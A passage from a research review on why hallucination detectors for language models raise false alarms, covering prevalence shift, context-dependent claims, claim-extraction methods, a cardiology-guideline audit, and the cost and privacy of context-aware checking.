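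A fixed reading model can still produce false positives, because it may know less than the model that wrote the text. The probes in the first study did worse on text from larger models, and the researchers suggest that a small model can't always verify a correct fact that a larger one knows. A company that upgrades its chatbot but keeps its old detector could therefore see more false alarms as the chatbot's answers improve.

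Detectors have more trouble when both the model and the dataset change than when only the model changes. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) tested a detector called GURI by moving it between three models without retraining it. GURI beat another detector, LOS-Net, in 17 of 18 of these tests. When the dataset changed too, GURI did no better on average than a baseline that used only the new model's confidence in its answers.

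Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that SAPLMA and their own probe, DRIFT, both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions without the two-answer prompts. But on RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. RAGTruth's errors can still be detected, since the Llama 2 model in SHAM-Bench, which reads the text itself and had been trained on RAGTruth, found many of them.

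Most of this favourable evidence consists of AUROC scores, which measure ranking. A detector can rank new text almost as well as before and still flag far too much of it at the old threshold. In that case a developer can keep the detector and choose a new threshold, but no threshold will help if the AUROC has fallen to chance.

### Adjusting scores when errors become rarer

If only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. For a detector that outputs probabilities, the formula in *Shift Happens* (2021) reduces to

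*s*′ = *s* × *p*′/*p* / (*s* × *p*′/*p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

where *s* is the original score, *p* is the prevalence in the tuning data, and *p*′ is the prevalence in the new data. Suppose 50% of the claims in the tuning data were wrong and the detector gives a new claim a score of 0.9. If only 5% of claims are wrong in real use, the corrected probability is 32%. A claim now needs an original score above 0.95 to be more likely wrong than right.

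The correction requires the original scores to be accurate probabilities, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident. It also requires new wrong claims to resemble the earlier wrong ones, and new correct claims to resemble the earlier correct ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people fall ill but each illness still causes the same symptoms.

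Text often violates the second condition. In the next table, 18% of wrong claims and 2% of correct claims in the tuning data receive a detector score of 0.9. In the last row, correct claims receive that score three times as often, perhaps because they come from informal conversations rather than encyclopedia articles.

| | Wrong claims scoring 0.9 | Sound claims scoring 0.9 | Share of these that are wrong |
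|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning data | 90 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 90% |
| Rarer errors, same kind of text | 9 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 32% |
| Rarer errors, different sound text | 9 of 50 | 57 of 950 | 14% |

The formula gives 32% in both of the last two cases because the only thing it uses from the new text is the prevalence of errors. Estimating that prevalence from the scores makes the result worse. In the last row, 66 of 1,000 claims score 0.9. Anyone who assumed the old rates of 18% and 2% still held would conclude that about 29% of claims were wrong, and would correct the score to 78% instead of the true 14%.

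Even when the correction is right, it has the same effect as raising the threshold. The detector still ranks claims in the same order, so it gets no better at telling wrong claims from correct ones.

The more reliable remedy is to label a random sample of claims from the text the detector will check. If 5% of claims are wrong, a sample of 500 contains about 475 correct ones, enough to measure a false positive rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. The same sample contains only about 25 wrong claims, so it measures recall much less precisely.

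## Sound text that looks false without its context

A labelled sample from real use helps only if the labels are right, and claims are often hard to label out of context. Some correct claims look false or uncheckable on their own because their meaning depends on the request, the surrounding sentences, the user's circumstances or the date. The error-free text in designed datasets contains few such claims, so tests on those datasets rarely expose this kind of false positive.

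A detector can flag sound text because it misreads the text, because the right source is missing or out of date, or because the definition of error covers statements that nobody presented as true. Better search helps only when the source is missing or out of date.

### Fiction, opinions and hypotheticals

When a user asks for a political thriller, the model may write that Prime Minister Eleanor Marsh resigned on Tuesday. No such prime minister exists, so a program that checks the sentence against the web will mark it false. The error types in *HAD* (2025) exclude "artistic or creative fiction", and a definition without such an exception wrongly counts the sentence as an error. A detector that has the exception will still make this mistake if it never sees the user's request.

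Statements made in role-play are harder to judge. If a chatbot playing Marie Curie says "I was born in 1867", the statement is false about the chatbot but true about Curie. If it said 1876, many judges would count an error, because the user may be revising for a history exam. Judges would disagree about whether it is an error for a fictional doctor to recommend 12 grams of paracetamol a day, three times the usual maximum, since a reader could take it as advice.

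There is little evidence on how often detectors flag fiction, partly because researchers tend to remove stories from their samples, as Ren and colleagues did. The closest measurement is in *WISE* (Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury, 2025), which tested ten small classifiers on 20,000 online posts, half satire and half fake news. The best one classified 87.6% of them correctly. Fiction may be easier for a chatbot's detector to recognize, because a request for a story is a much clearer signal than anything in a headline.

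A detector can wrongly flag an opinion when it looks for evidence that can't exist. "Lisbon is the best city in Europe for a winter break" is neither true nor false, but "Economists agree that Lisbon is overpriced" is a factual claim about economists. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. Its instructions do not count a subjective statement as a factual contradiction, but they label a disputed opinion presented as established fact an "overclaim". *Sem-Detect* (2026) is more lenient towards peer reviewers and passes any claim that could plausibly result from a misunderstanding. If a reviewer overlooks a control experiment and writes that the paper has none, the claim would probably pass under that rule, but not under *HalluPeer*'s, which exempts only judgements and critique.

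There is better evidence on how opinions reach the checker. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared methods for extracting claims from 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. Annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. Of the sentences without one, SAFE extracted claims from 93.5% and DnD from 97.3%. An extracted opinion isn't always flagged, but a detector that treats missing support as an error will flag it. VeriScore, a stricter method, extracted claims from only 2% of the sentences without a factual claim, but it found nothing to check in 32% of the sentences with one.

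A detector can mark a sound hypothetical false if its extraction step drops the "if". For example, a program might extract "Sea level will rise two metres by 2050" from "If sea level rose two metres by 2050, Amsterdam would flood", then mark the extracted claim false. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every claim as verifiable can unfairly penalise examples and hypotheticals, but it doesn't report how often this happens. Losing the condition is the detector's error. Judges could still disagree about whether to check the claim that Amsterdam would flood, because that depends on what the Dutch would do about their dykes.

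### Facts that only the user knows

A user may mention that she is 72 and takes a blood thinner, and the model may repeat this in its answer. No web page confirms her age, so the answer should be checked against her own message. The program in the European cardiology study labels such statements "patient-specific" and never flags them. This prevents false alarms, but the program would also miss the error if the answer gave her age as 62. There seem to be no published measurements of how often other detectors flag users' own facts.

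Judges will disagree about statements that report a private event but include a claim anyone can check. "My doctor told me that antibiotics cure flu" may accurately report the conversation, but antibiotics don't cure flu.

### Pronouns and names without a referent

In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, podcast guest John Smith supports government regulations on electric vehicles. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search turns up evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, a fact-checker might judge the claim false, although that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

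Statements that can't be checked without their context are common in test data too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and had a language model assess each one without its document. They discarded about 42% because the model judged them ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to.

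Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context makes a claim look unsupported. They compared each extracted claim with a version that included as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both, and had a model decide whether the evidence supported each one. Depending on the extraction method and search engine, 4% to 6% of claims were unsupported on their own but supported in the fuller version. These were about a third of the unsupported claims that had any context to restore, so a detector that flags unsupported claims could avoid many of its flags by keeping the context.

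Missing context had the opposite effect slightly more often. Between 6% and 8% of claims had support on their own but not in the fuller version. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, because the two versions led to separate searches.

When a detector checks a claim without the words that show what it refers to, the detector is usually at fault, because those words were in the response. Reasonable judges differ on how much context a claim needs. For example, most American readers need no explanation of "the court" in a sentence about Bush and the Florida recount.

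### Statements that were true at the time

A detector that checks a 2019 conversation against today's web pages will flag "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" as false, even though it was true at the time, because the evidence is newer than the conversation.

Benchmark answers also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answers by July 2025, so a model that gave the current, correct answer would be marked wrong. Detectors that rely on a model's memory can likewise be out of date on recent events. For example, six of the models in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) had no stored knowledge that Myanmar's junta ended the country's state of emergency on July 31, 2025.

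Leading models make few mistakes of this kind when they are given the date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested LLM judges on 48 internet standards that newer documents had replaced. Some answers correctly cited the old document for a date when it was still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B flagged none of these 48 answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged at most three. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. Users seldom state the date in their questions, so a detector in real use has to get it from the conversation's records.

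The judges did worse when a newer document had updated the cited one without replacing it. Given only the texts, they each wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of 48 such citations. With a correct record of what was in force, three judges flagged none and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged four, so most of these false positives came from missing evidence.

Some of these cases are also debatable. In one, the text cited an older standard although a newer document had introduced version 1 of the same protocol, and all four judges objected. The older standard is officially still in force, but someone asking which document specifies the protocol may well want the newer one.

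### Simplified and reformatted text

"Antibiotics kill bacteria" is good enough for a patient leaflet, but a microbiologist could object that some antibiotics only stop bacteria from growing. Whether this counts as an error depends on the reader, and reasonable judges will disagree.

Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026), in *Hallucination or Creativity*, examined stories that a language model had written to explain scientific papers to various audiences. One story introduced a system called HERMES by comparing it to the Greek messenger god, and a detector flagged the name. The same detector missed a real error in that story, which expanded "FM" to "flash memory" instead of "foundation models". Argese and colleagues could not find a threshold that avoided both mistakes. As a judge, GPT-5.1 was more consistent with human judgement but too strict, because it flagged harmless additions that were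 not in the source paper. Argese and colleagues inspected the stories by hand and reported no error rates.

Some false positives arise because the definition of an error requires a source to support everything in an explanation written for beginners. *PlainQAFact* (2025) and *ReLay* (2026) both check simplified statements against the source and added explanations against outside evidence. *PlainQAFact* acknowledges that people have to use their own judgement to tell the two apart.

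Formatting can cause false positives even when the text copies its source correctly. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used a pattern-matching program to find invented figures in summaries of financial text. It checked three levels: amounts with a currency, amounts without one, and implied claims such as "revenue increased". Two annotators labelled a sample of the outputs, and Li and Liu compared the program's results with the labels on which both annotators agreed.

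At the first level, six of the program's seven false positives came from currency formatting. The program flagged figures as invented even though the model had copied them correctly from its source, in a form such as "$X million". At the third level, eight of nine false positives were faithful paraphrases, such as "remained stable". The false positive rates at these two levels were 13% and 12%. The program was supposed to pass an implied claim if its key word also appeared in the source, but this check evidently failed in some cases.

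The detector is clearly at fault in both groups, and its mistakes counted against the most careful model. On excerpts from real company reports that contained figures, it flagged 35% of the unmodified model's summaries for invented currency amounts. Li and Liu attribute these flags to formatting. The two models they had fine-tuned on financial text had rates of 83% and 91% over the whole test, so the main comparison still holds. However, false positives on this scale could easily reverse the ranking of two careful models.

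### True claims that a search can't confirm

A detector may flag a genuine reference to an obscure conference paper because the paper is in none of the databases it searches. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 genuine references (28% to 75%). The worst, HalRef, flagged 75% of the genuine references and 73% of the problematic ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this sample. HalRef was designed for papers in one format, which may partly explain this result. Badalova and Mayr attribute the false flags to errors in extracting references from PDF files and to gaps in the databases.

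News about people's private lives is also hard to confirm. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of real entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of real hard news. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 17.5% and 7.4%. Some of the wrongly rejected stories made claims about private life that the model couldn't verify. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash very rarely called real stories of either kind fake, so a judge need not treat missing confirmation as a sign that a story is false.

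Detectors perform poorly without outside evidence. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, asked GPT-5.4 to find altered sentences in Japanese newspaper articles from memory. Eleven of every twelve articles contained an alteration, but only 41.7% of the sentences the model flagged had been altered. In 30 cases the alteration had not made the text false, so a detector that correctly left it unflagged would have been scored as missing an error.

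Judges disagree about whether to flag something only because it was not found. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tells its judge not to flag an answer only because it includes information that the reference answer lacks, but an editor checking a bibliography would probably want a flag on every reference missing from the databases.

### The audit of cardiology answers

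The November 2026 audit of answers about European heart guidelines, mentioned earlier, allows a rough estimate of how often these faults occur together. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each with five passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran four variants of this system three times each and examined all 606 flags by hand:

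- 284 flags (47%) were true errors.
- 235 (39%) were the checker's mistakes, in which the claim agreed with the guidelines.
- 50 (8%) were differences between sources. An outside source supported the claim, and nothing in the guideline collection directly contradicted it.
- 37 (6%) were version mismatches, in which the claim followed a different edition of the guideline.

The version mismatches could reasonably count as errors, because a doctor who asks about current guidelines doesn't want the previous edition. Counting them would raise the share of correct flags from 47% to 53%. Some of the flags that the audit counted as the checker's mistakes may also be real errors. GPT-5.4, given the same passages, agreed with the flag in 113 of the 235 cases. A clinician confirmed the true errors but apparently did not review the flags counted as the checker's mistakes.

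The 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims. Claims that all four variants flagged were wrong more often than claims that only one flagged.

| Variants that flagged the claim | Distinct claims | True errors | Checker's mistakes | Source or version differences | Share that were true errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 13 | 28 | 9 | 26% |
| Two | 35 | 8 | 21 | 6 | 23% |
| Three | 20 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 35% |
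| All four | 55 | 31 | 18 | 6 | 56% |

In each run, the four variants checked the same claims with the same model and differed only in how they retrieved passages. If one variant retrieves a misleading passage, such as one about a different group of patients, the others may find a better one and pass the claim. A claim that really contradicts the guideline is likely to conflict with any relevant passage, so all four variants tend to flag it.

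Requiring the four variants to agree can't remove mistakes they share. If the splitting step drops a condition, or GPT-4.1-mini misreads a threshold, all four can flag the same sound claim. This probably explains many of the 18 checker mistakes in the bottom row. Requiring all four to agree would also have missed 28 of the 59 distinct true errors.

Public benchmarks have disputed labels too. After discarding statements that made no sense alone, Seo and colleagues judged 9.1% of the remaining 1,749 ambiguous and 6.7% mislabelled. In one ambiguous case, the document referred to a football club as "United" and the statement called it the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. The review reduced the number of statements labelled unsupported from 869 to 693 and raised the number labelled supported from 872 to 897. Under the original labels, detectors had therefore gained credit for flagging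 some sound statements. MiniCheck, one of the small trained detectors, fell from second to fifth among nine models after the corrections. However, language models had selected the labels that people re-examined, so the review may have favoured detectors whose verdicts resemble those models' verdicts.

### When context excuses a real error

A detector that treats everything in the conversation as true will miss errors that come from the user. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord must give 90 days' notice, when the law where she lives requires only 30, and asks when she has to leave. The model adds 90 days to the date of the notice. The answer is consistent with what she said, but it is 60 days too late, and she could be evicted if she relies on it.

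*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who go to court without a lawyer, calls this the most worrying outcome and probably the most likely. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models accepted false premises in legal questions. A user's word is good evidence of her age or rent but poor evidence of what the law requires. *Phare* (2025) applies a similar rule to absurd questions. A model asked to name the first canine president of the United States fails if it answers as though there had been one, and passes if it makes clear that the premise is made up.

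A checker that judges single claims without the conversation can miss errors. It could catch "Your landlord must give you 90 days' notice", but if the answer contains only a date, it needs the tenant's question to detect the mistake.

Lenient grading instructions can hide errors. The grading prompt in *TailorMind* (2026) tells the judge to assume that plausible news from after its training is real, and to trust reports that cite particular sports journalists. This prevents false alarms about recent events, but an invented transfer story attributed to ESPN would probably also pass.

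Shah and colleagues tested this danger by removing half of the replacements from their record, so that it wrongly listed some replaced documents as still in force. The judges could also read both the old and the new document. Without any record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 affected citations, but with the incomplete record it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

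A warning that the record was incomplete brought Gemini 3.1 Pro back to 22 and GPT-5.5 back to 23. It also brought back their false positives on documents still in force, which rose from none to 6 of 48 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8 of 48 for GPT-5.5.

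## What an evaluation that reads context must do

Many of the false positives described so far arise because a checker judges a sentence without the request, the surrounding text, the supplied documents or the date. An evaluation that uses this context has to take six steps:

1. Decide whether the passage asserts anything checkable.
2. Extract each claim with the words that fix its meaning.
3. Choose the standard for judging it (the world, a given document or the user's own stipulation) and the relevant date.
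4. Gather evidence.
5. Return a verdict of supported, contradicted or undecidable.
6. Grade how much each error matters to this user.

Researchers have built and tested methods for most of these steps, but none of the systems described here performs all six.

### An example to work through

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a very short story set at the frost fair on the Thames in 1814, followed by a factual note on the period for a class of twelve-year-olds. The invented reply is:

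> Hannah Pell sold gingerbread from a tent on the ice. At dusk she struck a match to light her lamp, and the river began to groan.
>
> Note for the class: This was the last frost fair held on the river. Most of the stallholders were watermen who could not work during the freeze. Queen Victoria was on the throne. Old London Bridge, whose narrow arches slowed the water, was pulled down in 1830.

A checker that searches for each sentence separately would probably flag both sentences about Hannah, because no record of her exists. It might also flag the sentence about the last frost fair, which doesn't name the river. The worst error in the reply is "Queen Victoria was on the throne", since Victoria was not born until 1819. But the checker would probably pass it, because she reigned for 63 years and the sentence looks true without its context.

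### Deciding whether a passage asserts anything

Early claim extractors such as SAFE turned nearly every sentence into claims, including opinions and similes. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instructed a model to extract only statements about a single event or state and to ignore advice, fiction and opinion. GPT-4 then extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 from short stories. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so GPT-4 still extracted about one claim per story. A detector that flags a whole response for a single unsupported claim could therefore still flag many stories.

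Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons, but VeriScore is so strict that it skips about a third of the sentences that contain a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, skips far fewer. It uses a model to decide whether each sentence contains anything checkable, given the question and the nearby text, and cuts mixed sentences down to their checkable part. On answers from Microsoft Copilot, it agreed with human annotators on 91.8% of sentences, compared with 79.0% for VeriScore.

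Claimify missed only 6% of the sentences with a factual claim, but it extracted claims from 12% of those without one, compared with 2% for VeriScore. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms might prefer VeriScore. Claimify can also misread items in long lists. The item "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be advice or a report of what a company did, and the line that shows which may lie outside the few sentences Claimify reads.

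*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called VERIFY that reads the whole response. It labels each unit of text as a fact, claim, instruction, disclaimer, question or something else, and checks only the facts and claims. In the frost fair reply, this step should exclude Hannah's story from the search for real-world evidence and keep the whole note.

### Extracting claims that keep their meaning

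A claim needs enough context to have one clear meaning, but each added detail is something a source may not confirm. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) therefore proposes two criteria. A claim should identify its people, events and circumstances without the surrounding text, and it should do so with the wording that the most documents would support. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to distinguish her from other people of that name. Adding her date of birth would make the claim harder to confirm, because few documents about her give it.

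Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it stands alone. Gunjal and Durrett tested it on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A checker reached the right verdict, using the right person's article, for 68.7% of the original claims and 74.7% of those rewritten with their method. A simpler rewriting prompt reached 76.2%, but in a sample of 25 claims it added only the necessary minimum in 16% of cases, compared with 52% for their method. Even with their method, the checker rejected only 38.8% of the unsupported claims, because articles about people with the same name seemed to support the rest.

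The wording of claims can greatly change a factuality score. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) scored the same machine-written biographies in several ways. The share of supported claims was 33% for bare claims, 46% after rewriting, and 61.5% when they rewrote each sentence before splitting it and gave the checker the full sentence alongside each claim.

When Wanner and colleagues compared individual claims, adding context changed 16% of verdicts from false to true and 3% from true to false. About half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun with a name. They also found that bad rewrites do less damage when the checker judges the original claim and uses the rewrite only as background. For example, one rewrite gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, so the checker judged the true claim that he began his wrestling career to be false.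 It got the verdict right when it judged the original claim this way.

Claims extracted from longer explanations can lose conditions as well as what their pronouns refer to. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted and found that 12.7% were incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted the claim without the condition about demand.

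In a second set of responses, chosen because they had many such faults, completing the claims changed 24.9% of the verdicts. Far fewer claims were then supported and many more were contradicted. The opposite happened with the biographies, probably because different kinds of words were missing. A claim about an unnamed "she" is hard to support, but a claim without its date or condition can be easier to support than the original, as with Queen Victoria. Adding context therefore reduces missed errors as well as false positives.

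VeriFact uses three models to look for incomplete claims, then a model to repair them. On the same difficult responses, 22.5% of its claims were still incomplete, compared with 43.4% for VERIFY and 56.7% for SAFE. Extraction is much more reliable on easier text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports a hand check of 410 claims from biographies and answers on science and geography.

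 In that paper (2026), only one claim misrepresented the response, and 13 (3.2%) could not be understood without more context.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a core statement and attaches its time, place and other conditions as separate parts, so a checker can reject a wrong year without rejecting everything else. On biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.079 to 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore.

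Splitting a claim into parts can also cause false positives. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger supplied the evidence for short claims, checking each claim whole gave F1 scores of 86.2% and 87.6% with two models, while TriQua, which splits claims, scored 85.9% and 83.5%. TriQua scored lower mainly because it rejected supported claims, since one failed part is enough to reject the whole claim. It makes sense to split a long answer but check a short, self-contained claim whole.

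Some sentences remain ambiguous even in context. If the context doesn't show who "they" are in "They will update the policy next year", Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. The extractor in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) can likewise return "Cannot be decontextualized". Skipping such a sentence avoids a false flag, but the evaluation should still record that it did not check the sentence.

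In the frost fair note, extraction has to add "in 1814" to the sentence about Queen Victoria and name the Thames in the sentence about the last fair.

### Choosing the standard and the date

The grading instructions in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) require the judge to first consider the type of request. For creative requests, the judge assesses internal consistency instead of truth about the world. For other requests, it assesses truth and, when recency matters, whether the claim is up to date. The paper uses a separate prompt to compare passages with their sources.

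That rule would not work for the teacher's request, which is partly creative and partly factual, so the evaluation has to choose a standard for each claim. It could excuse the error about Queen Victoria if it treated the whole reply as creative, and it would flag Hannah as an error again if it treated the whole reply as factual.

 

A user can also ask for false statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly with no prior context, but only 11.8% after an "opposite day" prompt. A checker given only the questions and answers would count most of the answers after the prompt as errors, although the model was probably following the prompt.

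The evaluation must check the teacher's note against the world as it was in 1814, and the story against the setting the teacher asked for. Friction matches date from the 1820s, so Hannah's match doesn't fit that setting. The mismatch isn't a factual error, because nobody presents the story as true, but a history teacher might want to know about it.

### Gathering evidence

VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and retrieves up to ten result snippets. In a human check, the first result helped to settle the claim 35.6% of the time and the last only 13.3%. Snippets often lack enough evidence for claims that connect two things. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned both the period and the stuffed tigers, so the claim was judged unsupported.

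VERIFY writes a query, reads the snippets and refines the query, for five rounds in all. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a pipeline called FaStFact instead uses longer passages from documents, because snippets can be insufficient. It also skips the search for some claims when the model is already confident, which saves money, but the model may be confidently wrong.

### Returning one of three verdicts

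Searches leave many claims unsettled. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results, which supported 176, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merged the last two groups as "unsupported". A detector that flagged every unsupported claim in this sample would have flagged 144, of which the evidence contradicted only 9.

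Song and colleagues also tried a prompt with three verdicts, but 2024 models did worse with it. The two-verdict version is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, now run with GPT-5, and still counts only supported claims as correct.

VERIFY labels each unit as supported, unsupported or undecidable. Two annotators examined 570 of the undecidable units and found that 57% were factual and 43% were not. Flagging all of them as errors would have been wrong more often than right, but many errors would have been missed if they had all been passed.

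Some undecidable units are opinions that the first step should have removed. Llama 3.1 405B described a guidebook as "a solid foundation" for learning the Debian operating system, which VERIFY marked as undecidable. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B described the book only as a guide to the basics, which VERIFY marked as supported. The larger model used more such adjectives and scored lower, even though it made fewer unsupported claims.

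### Grading severity for this user

VERIFY, VeriScore and TriQua do not grade how serious an error is. TriQua gives a wrong year in a film biography the same weight as a wrong dose in medical advice. The judge in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* scores claims from 1 to 5, with 4 for minor inaccuracies and 2 for significant errors. But it gives a 3 for "mixed or uncertain accuracy", so a half-wrong claim can receive the same score as one that nobody can check.

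A more useful test is whether the error would importantly change what someone does or believes when they rely on the claim for their stated purpose. OpenAI's split between major and minor errors is a start, but the same error can be major for one user and minor for another. For example, naming the wrong monarch matters a great deal in a history lesson but very little in a holiday photo caption. There is little evidence on how consistently people or models can make this judgement.

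The table shows the likely results for the frost fair reply.

| Statement | Sentence checked alone | Result with context | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah Pell sold gingerbread | Flagged | Fiction, nothing to check | – |
| Hannah struck a match | Flagged | Doesn't fit the 1814 setting, but not a factual error | Minor |
| This was the last frost fair on the river | Possibly flagged | Supported | – |
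| Most stallholders were watermen | Flagged | Undecidable, unless a source counts the stalls | – |
| Queen Victoria was on the throne | Passed | Contradicted: George III was king | Major |
| Old London Bridge was pulled down in 1830 | Flagged | Contradicted: it stood until the new bridge opened in 1831 | Minor |

The sentence-by-sentence checker raises four or five flags, but only one identifies a factual error. The full procedure finds both factual errors and puts the more serious one first.

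### VERIFY's results on real prompts

FactBench, the benchmark that accompanies VERIFY, contains 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations also used for AuthenHallu. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues started with 516,771 English opening messages. Removing duplicates and messages with redacted details left 294,333. They grouped these by topic and discarded 142,702 that fitted no group, most of them niche requests. They then used a model to classify the rest, and it labelled 45.8%, about 70,000, as calling for checkable answers.

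Two models then rated these prompts for clarity, relevance, general usefulness and feasibility, and about 4,200 passed. VERIFY graded the replies to them, and the researchers kept the prompts whose replies had the highest hallucination scores:

*H* = (*U* + 0.5*D*) / √*V*

Here *U* is the number of unsupported units, *D* the number of undecidable ones and *V* the number of checkable ones. The weight is 0.5 because roughly half of the undecidable units were found not to be factual. A reply twice as long as another, with the same proportion of each verdict, has a 41% higher score, so the score isn't an error rate.

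The benchmark's prompts, like those in *HaluEval-Wild*, come from real users but are much harder than ordinary user prompts. VERIFY found support for 75.7% of GPT-4o's units on the hardest of three difficulty levels and 91.6% on the easiest.

FactBench takes only the first message of each conversation, so it can't test whether a checker uses earlier turns.

To compare VERIFY with other methods, annotators judged 4,467 units from 160 responses. VERIFY's results had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs for factual units and 0.73 for the rest. The best competing method, FactCheck-GPT, reached 0.97 and 0.66. Four features of the test make this advantage hard to interpret:

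- VERIFY ran on Llama 3 70B and its competitors on the older GPT-3.5, so some of the gain may come from the model.
- The comparison used only units that both annotators considered self-contained and checkable, which excluded many of the cases where context matters most.
- The annotators put refuted and unsettled claims in one category, so the test doesn't show how well VERIFY separates them.
- In a separate check, VERIFY's extracted units covered only 78.4% of the facts that people found in the responses, and it cannot flag an error in a fact it never extracts.

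### Cost and privacy

Reading context is slow and expensive. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore makes about 60 calls to models and search engines and takes about 100 seconds to evaluate a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Five rounds of search per claim, as in VERIFY, would take 115 searches for the same response. In 2024, Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 responses with commercial models, or about $2.60 each.

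These costs rule out checking every reply while the user waits, but not checking a sample or giving flagged replies a second look.

Privacy is harder to deal with. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues removed the 30.9% of their prompts that contained redacted details, and Ren and colleagues also excluded conversations with redactions. Public datasets therefore lack many conversations in which a claim's meaning depends on the user's own circumstances. A company can evaluate such conversations internally, but rewriting a claim to stand alone can add private details to the search query. "She should stop taking it before surgery" identifies nobody, but the rewritten version may contain a patient's name, age and medicine. The evaluation should leave such details out of any query it sends to an outside search engine.

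### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

A language model that judges another model's text may have learned the same falsehoods. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of them, but if they miss the same errors, both will miss 20%.

Requiring outside evidence helps an evaluation catch false claims. FactCheck-GPT relies on its model's memory when a search finds nothing, and it accepted the claim that "Prompt Engineering" is a platform for testing prompts. VERIFY rejected the claim, since prompt engineering is a technique. But VERIFY uses the same model to extract claims and judge them, so a misreading during extraction can go uncorrected in the final judgment. VERIFY did not obviously favour its own family of models, and it gave Llama 3.1 405B the lowest share of supported units at every difficulty level.

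Model judges also disagree with people and with each other. In the VeriFact study, single models agreed only weakly with human annotators about which claims were incomplete, with an average kappa of 0.33. Pooling all the problems found by any of three models raised recall to 0.89. This works for finding claims to repair, because repairing a sound claim does little harm, but pooling verdicts in the same way would also pool all three models' false positives. In the TriQua study, two models from different families reached a kappa of only about 0.4 on whether the extractor had misused a qualifier.

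### "Undecidable" as an escape

A judge could avoid every mistake by calling all difficult claims undecidable. An evaluation should therefore report how often the judge does this and give a range for the error rate. If the judge finds 85 of 100 claims supported, 5 contradicted and 10 undecidable, the error rate is between 5% and 15%, provided the other 90 verdicts are right. People can narrow the range by investigating a sample of the undecidable claims.

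That sample has to come from the model being tested. In the VERIFY study, 31.6% of GPT-4o's undecidable units were not factual, compared with 49.0% of Llama 3.1 405B's. A fixed weight of 0.5 is about right for Llama but penalizes GPT-4o too heavily.

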